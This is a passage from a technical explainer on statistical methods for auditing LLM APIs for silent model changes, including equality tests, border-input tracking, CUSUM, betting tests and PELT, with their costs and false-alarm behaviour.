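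The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models, with 25 prompts, ten replies to each, and a 5% false-alarm rate. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial Llama endpoints with the weights Meta had released and found that 11 served a different distribution. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The test scored low on TinyChange partly because many of the changes are small, but its settings also matter. Chauvin and colleagues later ran it at temperature zero on an extended version of the benchmark, where it scored 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year.

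An outcome test is a special case of this method. If the similarity measure records only whether each reply passes a check, the test compares pass rates. Gao and colleagues describe this as relatively coarse, because two models can write very different replies and still have the same accuracy.

An auditor who suspects that a provider has swapped one model for another can use an even cheaper test. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in how often they pick each option. An audit used five such prompts and 250 requests, and usually told 16 current models apart. It cost between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models they priced.

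Their method can also estimate which model is answering and what share of requests it handles, if you have stored results from candidate models. That could help with a partial rollout, but they tested these estimates only in simulations. A changed system prompt or sampling setting can also trigger the test, which can't show on its own which kind of change occurred.

A negative result is weak evidence with any of these methods. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers and warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a reseller serves the model it advertises, since the test covers only the sampled prompts.

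### Border inputs

Chauvin and colleagues designed a second method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), for services that return only text. It sends *border inputs* at temperature zero. These are the prompts described earlier, whose top candidates for the first token are nearly tied, so a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

The auditor first sends many very short prompts, three times each, and keeps those whose first output token varies between repeats. Five of these border inputs are enough. The auditor samples each one 50 times as a baseline, then three times at every later check, and measures how much each token's share has changed.

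For example, suppose an unchanged model answers a border input with either of two tokens equally often. Three replies to that input will all match a quarter of the time, so a match on one input is weak evidence of a change. All five inputs would give matching replies in the same check only about once in 1,000 checks.

B3IT scored 0.9 on the extended benchmark and cost $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, the next-best method that needs only text, scored 0.61 at the same cost. In a separate search of 131 inexpensive endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 76% after 2,000. They left out expensive endpoints, so the share for flagship models is unknown. B3IT also fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the auditor then can't see the first token.

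The confirmed change in the 23-day field run was large. Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model. A change counted only if the new pattern lasted at least four days, so the study would have missed brief faults.

Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many providers' services behave differently at exactly zero temperature than just above it, for reasons that remain unexplained. An auditor whose product uses a higher temperature therefore can't assume that a change at zero affects the product's users.

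After a change, the old border inputs may no longer be tied, and the auditor has to find new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sending the same prompts to every model, but each measurement takes 800 short requests. In controlled trials with hourly measurements, its monitor detected changes of model version, serving software and quantisation at the next measurement. It took 18 measurements to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

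Their live results show how sensitive such a detector can be. In December 2025 the provider Parasail confirmed that one alarm matched a move to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. In November, nearly every measurement of a Kimi K2 model on DeepInfra counted as a new change. A developer can't investigate an alarm every few hours, and most of those changes may have made no difference to users.

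### Alarms while the record grows

An hourly test at the 5% level raises about 1.2 false alarms a day even if nothing changes. Online detectors control false alarms in different ways, and some don't guarantee any limit on the false alarm rate.

CUSUM (cumulative sum) is the classic online method. After each observation $x_n$ it updates a score,

$$M_n=\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\max(M_{n-1},1),$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of that observation before and after the change. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. In the 60-day example, where the pass rate falls from 81% to 67%, each failure multiplies the score by 1.74 and each pass multiplies it by 0.83. The maximum stops a long run of passes from pushing the score so low that a later drop takes weeks to show.

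The usual measure of false alarms is the *average run length*, the average time to a false alarm when nothing changes. A threshold of 36,500 guarantees an average run length of at least 36,500 marks, or one year at 100 questions a day. After the drop in the example, the score would reach that threshold in about two days. But the guarantee applies only to the average. If false alarms arrive at random and average one a year, about 63% of years contain at least one.

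CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average detection delay for a given run length, but only if the auditor knows the pass rates before and after the update in advance. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a method that has the same kind of run-length guarantee but needs only a limit on the normal average score and limits on how high or low a score can be.

*Betting tests* can give a stricter guarantee by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new observation, at odds that give no expected profit if nothing has changed. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however often the auditor looks. According to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), this stricter control often means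 a longer delay in detecting a change.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, added a tolerance, so that the test ignores unimportant changes. A scoring program rates the replies of the original and current models to the same prompt, giving scores $b$ and $b'$. The test then multiplies its money by

$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

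where $\phi$ is a small neural network trained on earlier scores to tell the models apart. Dividing by $e^{\varepsilon}$ means that the test can't expect to make money unless the two models' scores differ by more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The auditor could set $\varepsilon$ to the difference that a harmless change of sampling settings produces.

Fine-tuning had weakened the safety training of the Llama 3 versions tested. With no tolerance, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs of 2,000 samples, and false alarms stayed below 5%. The test isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare phrase triggers. It also needs replies from the original model, which may no longer be available after a silent update, so the auditor would have to save enough replies beforehand.

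The method in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares new data with a saved sample instead of a second live model. Its guarantee on the average run length is only approximate, but in the paper's experiments 30 saved observations were enough to control the run length well.

The Page–Hinkley test is simpler than PELT. It adds up how far each score falls below the running average, less a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the total has risen far enough above its lowest point. AI Stupid Level uses an allowance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.30 for daily coding scores. If scores run from 0 to 1 and there is no noise, a lasting drop of 0.10 after 30 steady days triggers an alarm on the fourth day of lower scores, and a drop of 0.05 triggers one on the tenth. A drop of 0.02 never triggers one, because the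 running average adjusts to the lower scores before the total reaches the threshold. None of the site's 75 detectors had raised an alarm by 8 November 2026, but this doesn't show that the models had stayed the same, since the test can miss small drops.

Li compared three methods on scores from a grader that had become slightly more lenient, using chatbot answers and summaries:

| Method | False alarms, chatbot answers | False alarms, summaries | Changes detected, chatbot answers | Changes detected, summaries |
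|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary z-test after every score | 75% | 67% | No meaningful figure | No meaningful figure |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |
| Betting test | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |

The z-test's detections mean little because it raised so many false alarms, some before the grader had changed. Li designed the betting test, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Rerunning PELT every day has the same problem as the repeated z-test. The earlier limit of 0.35% on the chance of a false cut applies to one search of a 60-day record. If the auditor reruns the search every evening on the latest 60 days, the limits for a year of searches add up to 128%. The actual chance of at least one false cut that year is lower because consecutive searches share most of their data, but the MDL penalty doesn't limit it. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a similar problem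 with ADWIN, a popular online detector that limits false alarms within one window of data but not over the whole stream.

An auditor who wants to run PELT every day can simulate years of daily searches on data with no change, then raise the penalty until only 5% of those years contain a false report. Otherwise, it's better to use an online detector for alarms and run PELT once, on a date fixed in advance.

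### Using a cheap detector to choose the dates

Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it doesn't measure whether the model still writes working code. Measuring that requires outcomes, and much more data. An auditor who uses both can date the change from the log-probabilities and measure its practical effect from the outcomes. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probability alerts to trigger deeper investigations, and Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, similarly treats an alarm as a reason for an audit or human review.

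The auditor decides beforehand which outcomes to compare, how many days to include on each side of an alarm and which statistical test to use. When the detector raises an alarm, the auditor compares outcomes before and after that date. The date comes from separate requests, so the test needs no penalty for searching the outcomes for a date. If the detector raises alarms on several dates, the auditor should divide the 5% false-alarm rate among them.

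A test at one proposed date can detect smaller changes than the MDL search. With 100 fresh questions a day and 30 days on each side of the date, the test has a 90% chance of detecting a drop of about 3.4 points from 80%, compared with 5.7 points for the search. With a fixed set of questions, the drops are about 2.2 points for the test and 3.6 for the search.

It can also save money, because the auditor doesn't need to collect outcomes every day. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% at a known date takes sets of 3,900 answers. Each set costs about $48 at the GPT-4.1 prices used earlier, if the answers run to 1,000 tokens. The auditor pays that once for a baseline and again after each alarm, whereas the 360 questions a day that the MDL search needs would cost about $1,600 a year. The same frozen reference should answer the questions for the baseline and after each alarm.

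The savings depend on how the service behaves. If it changes as often as the DeepInfra endpoint seemed to, the auditor has no stable period to use as a baseline. If the provider fixes a fault within hours, the auditor may collect the second set of answers too late. A detector that sends "x" to an API can't detect a new system prompt in the provider's chat product.

No published study appears to have tested this combination on silent updates. Until one does, an auditor who can afford it should also keep collecting a few outcomes every day, so that PELT can search the complete record for lasting changes that the cheap detector missed.
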